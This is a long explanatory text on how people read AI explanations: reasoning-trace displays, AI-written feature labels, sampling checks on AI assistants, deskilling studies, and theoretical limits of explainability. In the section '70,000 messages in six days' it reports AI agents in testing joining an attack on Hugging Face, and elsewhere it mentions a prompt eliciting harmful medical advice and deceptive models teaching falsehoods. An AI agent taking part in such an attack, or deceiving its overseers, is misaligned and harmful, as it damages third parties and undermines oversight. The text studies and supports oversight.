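Without the hint, 58% of the reasoning texts contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% with the hint. In most of the 85% without such a step, the answer was probably settled before the model wrote its first sentence.

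ReTrace could still divide such a text into a problem definition, a first solution, some checking and a final answer. The diagram would be easy to read and could match the text perfectly, but it would give the false impression that the model had worked its way to a conclusion.

### What a reading aid can claim

A display like ReTrace can help people navigate a text and see what it contains, but that doesn't mean it shows how the model reached its answer. Felder and colleagues make the same distinction, and state that ReTrace doesn't assess whether the text matches the model's underlying computation. Readers may not make this distinction themselves. One participant in their trial said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result".

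The wording on the display can make the limit clearer:

| Misleading label | More accurate label |
|---|---|
| How the model decided | What the model wrote before its answer |
| The model spent 65% of its time checking | 65% of the steps in this text are about checking |
| Correction (when nothing changed) | Checked again, same result |
| Key step (chosen from the wording) | Step that an AI picked out as important; nobody has measured its effect |

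A short notice above the loan officer's summary might read: "An AI wrote this summary of the model's reasoning text. The text may leave out what decided the answer." To check whether officers understand this, a tester could ask them if the display proves that missed payments caused the decision. The correct answer is "no".

A developer or auditor can also measure some of the steps. Measuring every step of a 300-step text with 50 runs each takes 15,000 runs, which is too many for routine use. Measuring only at the start of the text and at the three boundaries between ReTrace's phases takes 200 runs and shows in which phase the answer became likely. If the model already gives the same answer in 49 of 50 runs from the start, the display should show this above the diagram, before the reader opens any blocks.

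This requires the full reasoning text and a way to restart the model partway through it. Felder and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because few reasoning models showed their complete text at the time. If a bank buys a model that provides only a summary of its reasoning, the loan officer can't check the summary against the original, and the bank can't measure which steps mattered.

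## Having another AI do part of the reading

When an explanation is too long for a person, another AI model can read some of it first. The language model that labels and summarises reasoning steps in ReTrace is one example. Such an assistant can do four kinds of work:

- label something, such as an internal feature
- group similar items, such as the features in an attribution graph
- summarise a long text or describe a chart in words
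- criticise an explanation, or another assistant's account of it, by looking for mistakes.

A person then reads the result instead of the original, which saves time but hides the assistant's mistakes. The assistant therefore needs a test separate from those of comprehension and faithfulness.

### Labelling a feature and scoring the label

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual way of labelling features automatically in 2023. *ADAG* describes how one model writes a label and another tests it:

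1. A program collects texts in which the feature was active and marks the words where it was most active.
2. A language model reads the marked texts and writes a label, such as "missed loan payments".
3. A second model receives the label and some texts without marks, and predicts how active the feature will be at each word.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means that the label is no help.

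Here is an invented example:

| | She | missed | two | payments | last | year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "missed loan payments" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation of 0.96 can overstate the label's quality if the labelling model saw too narrow a range of texts. Suppose the feature responds to anything a person can miss, but the labelling model saw only texts about loans. In the new sentence "He missed the last train home", the real activity is 8 at "missed" and 3 at "train", while the second model predicts 0 throughout. Across both sentences, the correlation falls to 0.68.

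A fair score needs texts that the labelling model hasn't seen, because the texts it has seen can fit a wrong label. This happened when Ameisen and colleagues wrongly thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5. *ADAG* scores its labels on the same texts that the labelling model read, so its scores measure how well a label sums up those texts and may overstate how well the label would work on others.

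A high score also shows only that another model can use the label. Most people would find it hard to predict anything from "ridiculous-to-introductory", one of *ADAG*'s labels.

### Three ways to describe an attribution graph

To read an attribution graph, someone has to name its features and group the related ones. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate that this takes a researcher one to two hours per graph. Three recent systems automate this work in different ways.

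*ADAG* works with a model's own neurons. For each one, it calculates how much every earlier word contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely next word. It then groups neurons with similar causes and effects, and language models label the groups. *ADAG* considers the whole text because nearby words often don't explain enough of a neuron's activity. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

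Patel and colleagues' system is simpler. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five snippets and the words the feature promotes. The same model then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the remaining features in batches and corrects the result.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses a language model only to write four or five prompts related to the original. It then measures each feature on all of them and uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role and a name. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature was active at the word "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the related prompts it was also active at "the" and "as", most strongly just before "capital", so the method classified it as promoting "capital". A researcher who doubts a name can look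 up which rule produced it.

| System | Test | Automatic | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ADAG* | Correlation for labels of what activates a group | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| *ADAG* | Correlation for labels of what a group promotes | 0.812 | 0.648 |
| Patel and colleagues (top 50 features) | A model picks the one feature in ten that belongs to a group | 80.8% | 66.6% |
| Patel and colleagues (top 50 features) | A model picks the five texts in ten that belong to a group | 81.7% | 81.8% |
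| Birardi and Paulo | Swapping features changes the answer as intended | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

The automatic systems seem to match or beat people, but each test has a weakness. *ADAG* compared its labels with one expert's, on eight groups from a single graph. For each group it used the best-scoring of the model's 20 labels, which favoured the model. Even so, the expert did much better at describing what activated the "say Austin" group, scoring 0.665 against the model's 0.437.

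Patel and colleagues' system groups features by how similar their descriptions are, so it should do well when a judge matches features to groups by description. The test with texts is less circular, and in that test the human and automatic groups did equally well. Neither test used the names people had given their groups, because a language model wrote new descriptions for those groups too.

Birardi and Paulo's test is the most convincing of the three, because they ran it on the model being explained. They turned down the features for one state, turned up those for Texas and checked whether the model answered "Austin". Random features never worked, and choosing the most influential features worked for 6 of the 49 states. The groups therefore contain features that affect the answer. But the two extra successes over the human labels mean little, because a person had labelled only the Texas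 graph, and the groups for the other 49 states were automatic in both comparisons. Birardi and Paulo also tried several combinations of groups and several strengths, and counted a swap as a success if any combination worked.

Results also varied by subject. Across all pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded, compared with only 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. Without human labels for those subjects, nobody can tell whether the grouping, the graphs or the features caused the lower success rates.

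### What the labels get wrong

Patel and colleagues tested their system on 100 questions like the Dallas one. It found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. In two others, the graph contained the step but the system missed it. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show how the model did the sum. Descriptions of single features don't contain that information, and the system ignores the arrows between features and their positions in the network.

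A label can also lead a reader to the wrong prediction. *ADAG* examined a prompt that got Llama to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. It labelled one group of neurons "pills safety redirect", and switching that group off raised the share of harmful answers to 88%, as a reader would expect. But switching off a group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered the share to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what the labels suggest. Each figure comes from 50 answers, but the differences are too large to be chance. Switching off neurons can disturb a model in several ways, so the labels may correctly describe what the neurons respond to and still predict poorly what happens without them.

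The savings are still large. Birardi and Paulo's system takes 14 to 24 minutes of computer time to process one prompt. Patel and colleagues' system costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. They annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, which would cost about $50 at the lower price and would take a person at least 1,000 hours. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated how interesting the graphs were, which helped the researchers choose ten to read. Two of these were worth reporting. In one, the model was completing a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", and features for rivers were active although the sentence hadn't mentioned water, apparently because the model was preparing to name a fork of a river.

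This works well for finding examples but poorly for showing that something is absent. The researchers didn't review the other 990 graphs, so they don't know how many interesting ones the rating model missed.

### Text beside a chart

Loan officers may well see a chart with an AI-written paragraph next to it, though most will never open an attribution graph. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) measured how such text affects people's ratings. Each of the 128 participants saw the same seven charts twice, once with the text and once without, in random order. These included SHAP and LIME charts, a heat map of a circuit board and a chart about credit risk. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text from an image of each chart and some facts about the model behind it. The text described that model's purpose and how to read the chart, then interpreted the case shown.

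| Average rating (1 to 5) | Chart alone | Chart with text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

The differences were moderate, at 0.47 and 0.39 of a standard deviation of people's changes in rating. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts, and rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were similar. An earlier group of 63 people, who read text by an older model, GPT-4o, also had similar results.

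The experiment measured only how well participants thought they understood. They didn't have to predict an output, find an error or answer a question about a chart. Truss and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that convincing text could create an illusion of understanding as easily as real understanding.

The time people spent suggests that many didn't read the text closely. The published example, the text for the circuit board, is about 200 words long and would take about 50 seconds to read. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, though the true increase could be anywhere from zero to about 12%. A 12% increase would amount to 50 seconds only if people had spent about seven minutes on each chart without text. They probably skimmed the text, or read it and spent less time on the chart.

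Trust may also have risen because the researchers had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any known improvements in accuracy. For the circuit board, the text included an earlier study's finding that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That finding is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone read the heat map. Perceived understanding also rose most for the circuit board.

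Whether more trust is good depends on the model. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, people who understood a biased lending model better trusted it less. Truss and colleagues didn't compare good models with bad ones, so their result can't show whether people trusted the right ones. A bank could test this by showing officers charts of a sound model and a faulty one, each with and without text, and asking all four groups the same prediction questions. Some of the texts should contain a planted mistake, such as a claim that income lowered the score when the chart shows that it raised it, to identify officers who repeat the mistake because they are reading the text instead of the chart.

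### 70,000 messages in six days

Sometimes there is so much material that people have to use an AI assistant to read it. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how outsiders tried to work out what the agents had done and why.

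Reading 70,000 messages at one minute each takes about 1,170 hours. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. If each had read for eight hours a day, they would have had 144 hours between them, enough for an eighth of the messages. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

They therefore handed much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents", using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Models sorted the messages into categories and searched the transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the investigators tried to check the most important claims by hand. They also had the models set out each argument with its evidence, so a person could judge whether it made sense.

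According to Greenblatt, the models' reports were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Each model could read only a tiny part of the transcripts at once, so no model knew everything that had happened either. The investigators learned some of the facts they now consider most important only on their third and last visit, after OpenAI had given them a more complete set of transcripts. Until then, they had also mistaken one agent's name for that of a project phase.

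The investigators sometimes dealt with unreliable labels by settling for less detail. The model that categorised messages was especially bad at telling two categories apart, so they combined the two in their chart. This made the chart less detailed but more likely to be right. A bank could do the same if its assistant kept confusing "existing debt" with "missed payments" when sorting officers' notes.

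### How many results to check

Checking everything by hand would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, so a person has to check a sample. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n labels contains no wrong ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59,

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048,

so the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label. Rare mistakes need far larger samples:

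| Share of labels that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one | Time at two minutes per label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

As a rule of thumb, the sample size is 3 divided by the share of wrong labels. Conversely, if someone checks 59 labels properly and finds nothing wrong, the true share is probably below 5%, though it could still be 3 or 4%. If they find three wrong labels, the best estimate is 5%, but the true share could be from about 1% to 14%.

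These figures hold only if the checker recognises every wrong label. Someone who notices only half of them needs to check 119 labels instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding one. People easily agree with a label they have already read, so the checker should first write their own label from the snippets and then compare the two. Mixing in a few labels that belong to other features shows how many wrong ones the checker catches.

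The sample must be random and must include what the assistant rejected. Finding what Patel and colleagues' rating model missed would require sampling the 990 graphs it rejected, since the ten it selected contain no information about the others. A small random sample can also answer a question about the whole collection. METR drew 30 agents' records at random and found that 9 of the agents had received work initiated by one coordinating agent. That suggests a share of about 15% to 50% among all the agents, which is imprecise but enough to show that the coordinator mattered.

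Some mistakes usually matter more than others, but random sampling doesn't account for this. In the lending case, the bank could check every summary for an applicant near the 0.70 threshold and a random sample of the rest. It should report the two sets of results separately, because mistakes may be more common near the threshold, and combining the results would then distort the overall estimate.

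### Mistakes that the assistant shares

An assistant may miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. Language models learn from similar texts, and Poché and colleagues found that language models can often predict a classifier's mistakes without being shown any explanation. Suppose a language model decides loans and gets 50 out of 1,000 wrong. An assistant that catches 90% of the mistakes leaves 5 for people to find. But if both models wrongly treat self-employed people as unlikely to repay, the assistant may not flag the refusals of self-employed applicants as mistakes. If it therefore catches only 40% of the mistakes, it leaves 30.

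Testing with planted errors can hide this problem, because testers tend to plant mistakes that stand out. The bank should also measure how many of the lending model's own past mistakes the assistant catches, using cases that people have since investigated.

Asking the assistant to criticise its own work may not help much. When Patel and colleagues' system reviewed and corrected its groups, its score for matching features to those groups rose only from 92.3% to 93.4%. An assistant from another company might make different mistakes, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately. Patel and colleagues repeated their tests with AI judges from three companies and got much the same ranking each time. This rules out a bias specific to one judge as the explanation, though all three could share a bias.

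One reply to this objection is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, as it was with the paths drawn on Vasconcelos and colleagues' largest mazes. An assistant might need hours to find the one passage in 1,300 transcripts that shows why an agent acted as it did, and a person can read that passage in a minute. The person can then check whether the passage supports the claim without having to trust the assistant's judgement. Greenblatt's demand for evidence with every argument relies on this kind of checking.

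Experimenting on the system is an even better check, because the result doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement. If an assistant writes that missed payments decided a loan application, the bank can remove them from the application and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes.

Omissions are much harder to check than the claims an assistant makes. An officer can check a summary's claim about income against the application, but can't tell from the summary alone that it left out a reason. Someone can check "an agent did this" by reading one passage, but would have to read everything to confirm "no agent did this". For claims like the second, a tester can hide known examples in the material and count how many the assistant finds. If it finds 18 of 20, it probably finds between 68% and 99% of similar passages. It may still miss most passages of a kind the tester didn't think to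 hide.

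## Training readers and keeping their skill

Charts, viewers and assistants change what the reader sees, but a bank could also train its loan officers to read explanations better. General experience doesn't seem to be enough. It didn't clearly help the practitioners in Kaur and colleagues' study, and a technical background didn't help people trace the steps of a reasoning text. Training would probably have to be specific to the model and the kind of explanation.

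### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a neural-network system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched it for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

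AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that tries sequences of moves and picks the most promising one. Schut and colleagues assumed that if a concept guides this choice, the network should represent it more strongly along the chosen sequence than along a rejected one. They looked for weights, one for each number in a layer of the network, that gave the chosen sequence a higher weighted total at every step. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, 5, 2 and 4 after the chosen move and 3, 2 and 6 after a rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give totals of 5 and 3, so they fit. The method picks the fitting weights with the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.

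To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of it, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves. They then filtered the results twice:

- Teachability: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
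- Novelty: they tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but a grandmaster may still have thought of it before.

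In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to attack a knight and tempt Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn move weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen and come out ahead, whereas without the pawn move White would be lost.

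Each grandmaster received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They first tried the puzzles alone, then studied them with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
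| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth gain as 6 points, but 7 of 15 is 9 points above 6 of 16.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Whole-puzzle changes with this average and this pattern of rises and falls would have an ordinary standard error of at least about 0.32. Even at that minimum, the gain could be from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

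The cause of the gain is also unclear. No grandmaster took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, so the second set of puzzles may just have been easier. The grandmaster with the lowest first score gained most and the one with the highest gained least, as would happen if luck played a large part in the first round. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it less likely with players who already search for such moves. Adding puzzles on untaught concepts would help to identify the cause, because scores on those should stay flat if the gain came from learning the taught concepts. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems right.

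### The zone of proximal development

Schut and colleagues chose world champions because of psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. People learn little from tasks they can already do or can't do even with guidance. AlphaZero's concepts might be within a grandmaster's zone but far outside a club player's.

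For a loan officer who reads single attribution bars correctly, more practice with single bars is too easy to fall within the zone of proximal development, and an attribution graph with 55 nodes is probably too hard. Working out with a colleague why debt counts for less at one income than at another may be about right. A trainer can't tell from the theory where each officer's zone lies, and so has to find it by testing the officer with and without help.

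It also isn't clear how far the chess method applies outside chess. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would be unhappy with methods they couldn't fully explain to their peers. In lending, past applications are something like puzzles, but there is no system like AlphaZero that nearly always gives better answers than the loan officer.

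### What Go players learned from

The evidence from Go covers many more people. AlphaGo, another Google DeepMind system, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues on the quality of individual moves in human games. Move quality stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program based on the same kind of technology came out. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off at about two points above its earlier level. Younger players improved more than older ones.

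The timing suggests that players improved once they could consult a program themselves, and that watching AlphaGo's games wasn't enough. A comparison by Shin and colleagues, described in the same review, supports this. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the program and didn't clearly improve, while their peers outside the army did. Army life may have held the soldiers back in other ways too.

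According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, serious go players everywhere now use AI programs to teach and to review games. A player can enter a move, see at once how the program rates it and try another, a kind of feedback that loan officers don't get.

Some of the improvement may be copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017. A player who memorises the program's openings will match it without knowing why the moves are good. But Shin and colleagues also found more new ideas in human openings, which is harder to explain by copying alone. None of this research tested whether players could tell when the program was wrong, which is the skill a loan officer needs most.

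### A model that teaches

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a language model should take the initiative in teaching people about itself, whereas a Go program responds only when the player asks. The model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and choose its next explanation or question accordingly. In one imagined example, a chess model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvres, and sets puzzles to match.

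Kim and colleagues suggest testing learners with new examples. Someone who has learned from the model what it rates as a good answer, for instance, should be able to predict its ratings of new answers. This is forward simulation again, and it needs a comparison group. They also suggest using language models in place of learners during development. This costs less than testing people, but it is risky because such models predicted a classifier's outputs so well without any explanation.

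The proposal includes no experiment and lists several difficulties. Conversations vary, so results are hard to repeat. A deceptive model could teach falsehoods, so the proposal favours methods that inspect the network directly when safety is at stake. Even an honest model often can't accurately explain why it behaves as it does. For example, Claude's explanation that it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is clear but doesn't describe the method it uses, so a student who learned it would misunderstand how Claude adds.

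One of their ideas, which could catch some of these mistakes, is to talk to the model while changing its internal features and compare its explanations with the effects of the changes. If its explanation is that it carries the 1, researchers could suppress the features for the last digit and see whether the answer changes as it should if the explanation is right. A loan officer couldn't do this, but a developer could use it to check a set of lessons before any officer sees them.

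### Why supervisors lose practice

Training builds skill, but using an AI system every day may erode it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument, mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate the work they can specify and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people learn to run a plant by running it, and they lose skills they don't use. When the machine fails, the operator is out of practice and faces an unusual problem that requires more skill than normal work.

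Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer was brought in because it makes better decisions than people, the supervisor has no good way to judge those decisions.

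The damage may stay hidden for years. The first supervisors of an automated plant used to run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the systems of the time were "riding on their skills", which later generations wouldn't have. Similarly, the first loan officers to use an AI score have already judged thousands of applications themselves, but their successors may never judge one without it.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Operators can't practise for faults that nobody has foreseen, so their training should teach general ways of finding out what is wrong. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. These arguments were based on experience and earlier research, not a trial. Three decades later, the review *The ironies of automation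 still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained even though the technology had improved.

### Doctors working without their AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. An important measure of their work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres began using AI to point out growths in late 2021. The centres then chose at random which examinations would use it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

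The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the drop. When the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

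The centres began choosing at random between AI and no AI only after they had introduced the system, so the randomisation doesn't make the before-and-after comparison fair. No similar centre went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the difference. The mix of patients matters a lot, because the odds of a finding were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over. The analysis adjusted for age and sex but may have missed other differences between patients. The confidence interval also matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 examinations as independent, so the uncertainty is greater than it suggests if a few doctors changed much more than the rest.

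Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to a system that searched with them. A reminder might restore the habit of careful searching faster than it would restore a lost skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a contrasting study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from working with such systems.

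### Learning a skill with AI at hand

The Polish doctors already had their skill. Two randomised experiments tested people who were still learning theirs.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise maths. Some used only their notes and textbook, some also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers. During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam taken without help, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them.

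The chatbot got only about half of the problems right, so some of the harm may have come from wrong solutions, which a newer model would rarely give. The researchers had also given the tutor correct answers and common mistakes, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of hints from that of accuracy. The tutor's huge advantage during practice had disappeared by the exam, so scores during training are a poor measure of what people have learned.

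In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group wasn't clearly faster at the tasks.

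Programmers who asked the assistant about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, did much better on the quiz than those who left the work to it. But the groups were small, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The quiz was also too early to show what people would remember a month later. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned to find errors.

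### A training programme for readers of explanations

None of these studies trained people to read explanations of an AI system. A programme for loan officers would have to borrow from them, and the bank should test it like any other untried method.

| Part of the programme | Closest evidence | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with feedback on cases with a known cause | Four grandmasters improved, with no comparison group | That officers get better at reading explanations |
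| Hints before answers | The maths tutor avoided the chatbot's harm | That hints help with AI explanations |
| Regular work without AI | Doctors found fewer adenomas unaided after AI arrived | That unaided practice prevents such a drop |
| Retesting when the model changes | None | All of it |

The bank needs to know for certain what caused the decisions in the practice cases. It could train one copy of the lending model to rely on postcodes and another to ignore them. An officer would study a few explained decisions, say which copy made them, and then see the same applications rerun with different postcodes. Other cases could contain a typing error or bars that belong to another applicant. Many should contain nothing wrong, and in some the right answer should be that the officer can't tell from the explanation. The cases can get harder as the officer improves, from obvious errors, such as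 debt payments of £6,000 a month, to subtle ones, such as an income that is only £3,000 too high.

Agreement with the model is a poor target for this training. The grandmasters could safely treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer, but an officer who learns to match the lending model will also learn its mistakes. The trainer should therefore score officers separately on predicting the model's output and on catching its errors. To check whether feedback helps, the bank could give half the officers the same cases without feedback, then test everyone on new cases right after training and again three months later.

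Each month, officers could judge some closed applications without a score or an explanation, including a few with planted errors. If officers normally judge 80% of these cases correctly, the bank would need about 290 cases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. It would need more if answers from the same officer tend to be alike. Fifteen officers who each judge 20 cases a month would supply 300, so the bank could track the team's accuracy from month to month, but not each officer's.

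A new version of the model can make good training out of date. If the retrained model ignores missed payments more than a year old, officers who learned the old pattern will confidently mispredict its decisions. The bank can retest them on applications where the two versions disagree, as Schut and colleagues did with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. Officers who keep predicting the old model's decisions need more practice before they rely on their understanding of the new one.

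## Judging when human reading is no longer enough

Some loan officers may be unable to tell a sound decision from a faulty one, even with training and a good chart. Whether the bank should then improve the explanation again or stop relying on people to read it depends on why the officers are failing.

### Three ways to fall behind

Readers may have too much material to get through. If so, they do well on an excerpt but badly on the whole, and their scores rise when they get more time.

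In other cases, too many parts interact for readers to follow. They can say what each part does but not what happens when several change at once, and extra time hardly helps. Halford and colleagues' experienced participants reached this limit at five variables.

Readers may also lack a concept that the explanation depends on, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's moves. Readers without the concept struggle even when the explanation is short and they have plenty of time. They may describe the same internal feature in different ways, or find a description that fits the examples they have seen but fails on new ones.

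| Problem | Sign that it has happened | Aid that might still help |
|---|---|---|
| Too much material | Scores fall as the text gets longer and recover with more time | Filters, summaries or an AI assistant, with a person checking a random sample |
| Too many interacting parts | Readers are right about single parts and wrong about combinations, even with more time | A display of two or three parts together, or a rerun of the system with several inputs changed |
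| Missing concepts | Readers with enough time still can't predict new cases | Lessons built on worked cases, or a program that expresses the concept |

A tester can find the cause by giving similar groups of officers the same questions under different conditions. Suppose the groups score 60% normally, 62% with unlimited time and 85% after an hour's lesson on why debt matters less at high incomes. The officers had enough time but were missing something that the lesson taught. The problems can also occur together, since an AI agent's log may be both very long and full of abbreviations the agent made up.

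### Yampolskiy's case for a hard limit

Some researchers argue that no aid can close these gaps for a sufficiently advanced system. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines two limits. Unexplainability means that, for certain decisions, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

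His example is a mortgage model with 100 input variables. An explanation that listed all 100, along with the network's weights, wouldn't be much use. Naming only the top two would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

His general argument for unexplainability comes from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model and its data but keep everything relevant to the decision. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no code can give each of the eight its own shorter string. The same is true at every length, so some strings can't be shortened without losing information. But this doesn't show that a particular bank's decisions are among them, and a network that has learned real patterns may make many decisions that can be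 explained briefly.

To argue for incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. Some proofs are too long or too difficult for anyone to follow, which is a real obstacle. His use of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about numbers have no proof, is weaker. A program that declines an applicant goes through a finite series of steps, and a record of those steps proves that the program declines this applicant, though there may be no proof that declining was right.

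Yampolskiy is mainly writing about superintelligent systems in new and unrestricted settings, and he accepts that people can understand narrow ones, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe. But he concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable. One of his own examples is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a strong player might well be able to check that.

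### What Suzuki and Wang proved

Suzuki and Wang prove that an AI system and its explanation can't meet four conditions at once, and they replace each condition with something measurable.

| Condition | What stands for it in the proof |
|---|---|
| The setting is complex | The shortest program that produces the right output from the input is long, on average |
| The system performs well | The system gives the right outputs high probability |
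| People can interpret the explanation | The explanation is short |
| The explanation is completely faithful | A fixed program can calculate the probability of every output from it, to any precision |

Suzuki and Wang need to assume only that nobody can interpret an explanation that is far too long. People may still fail to interpret a short one.

The result follows from a simple idea. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can work out how likely every output is, and can then give likely outputs short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The explanation plus the code for the right output is a complete recipe for that output, and no recipe can be shorter than the shortest one. Leaving out a small logarithmic term and a fixed constant,

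length of explanation + length of code ≥ length of shortest recipe.

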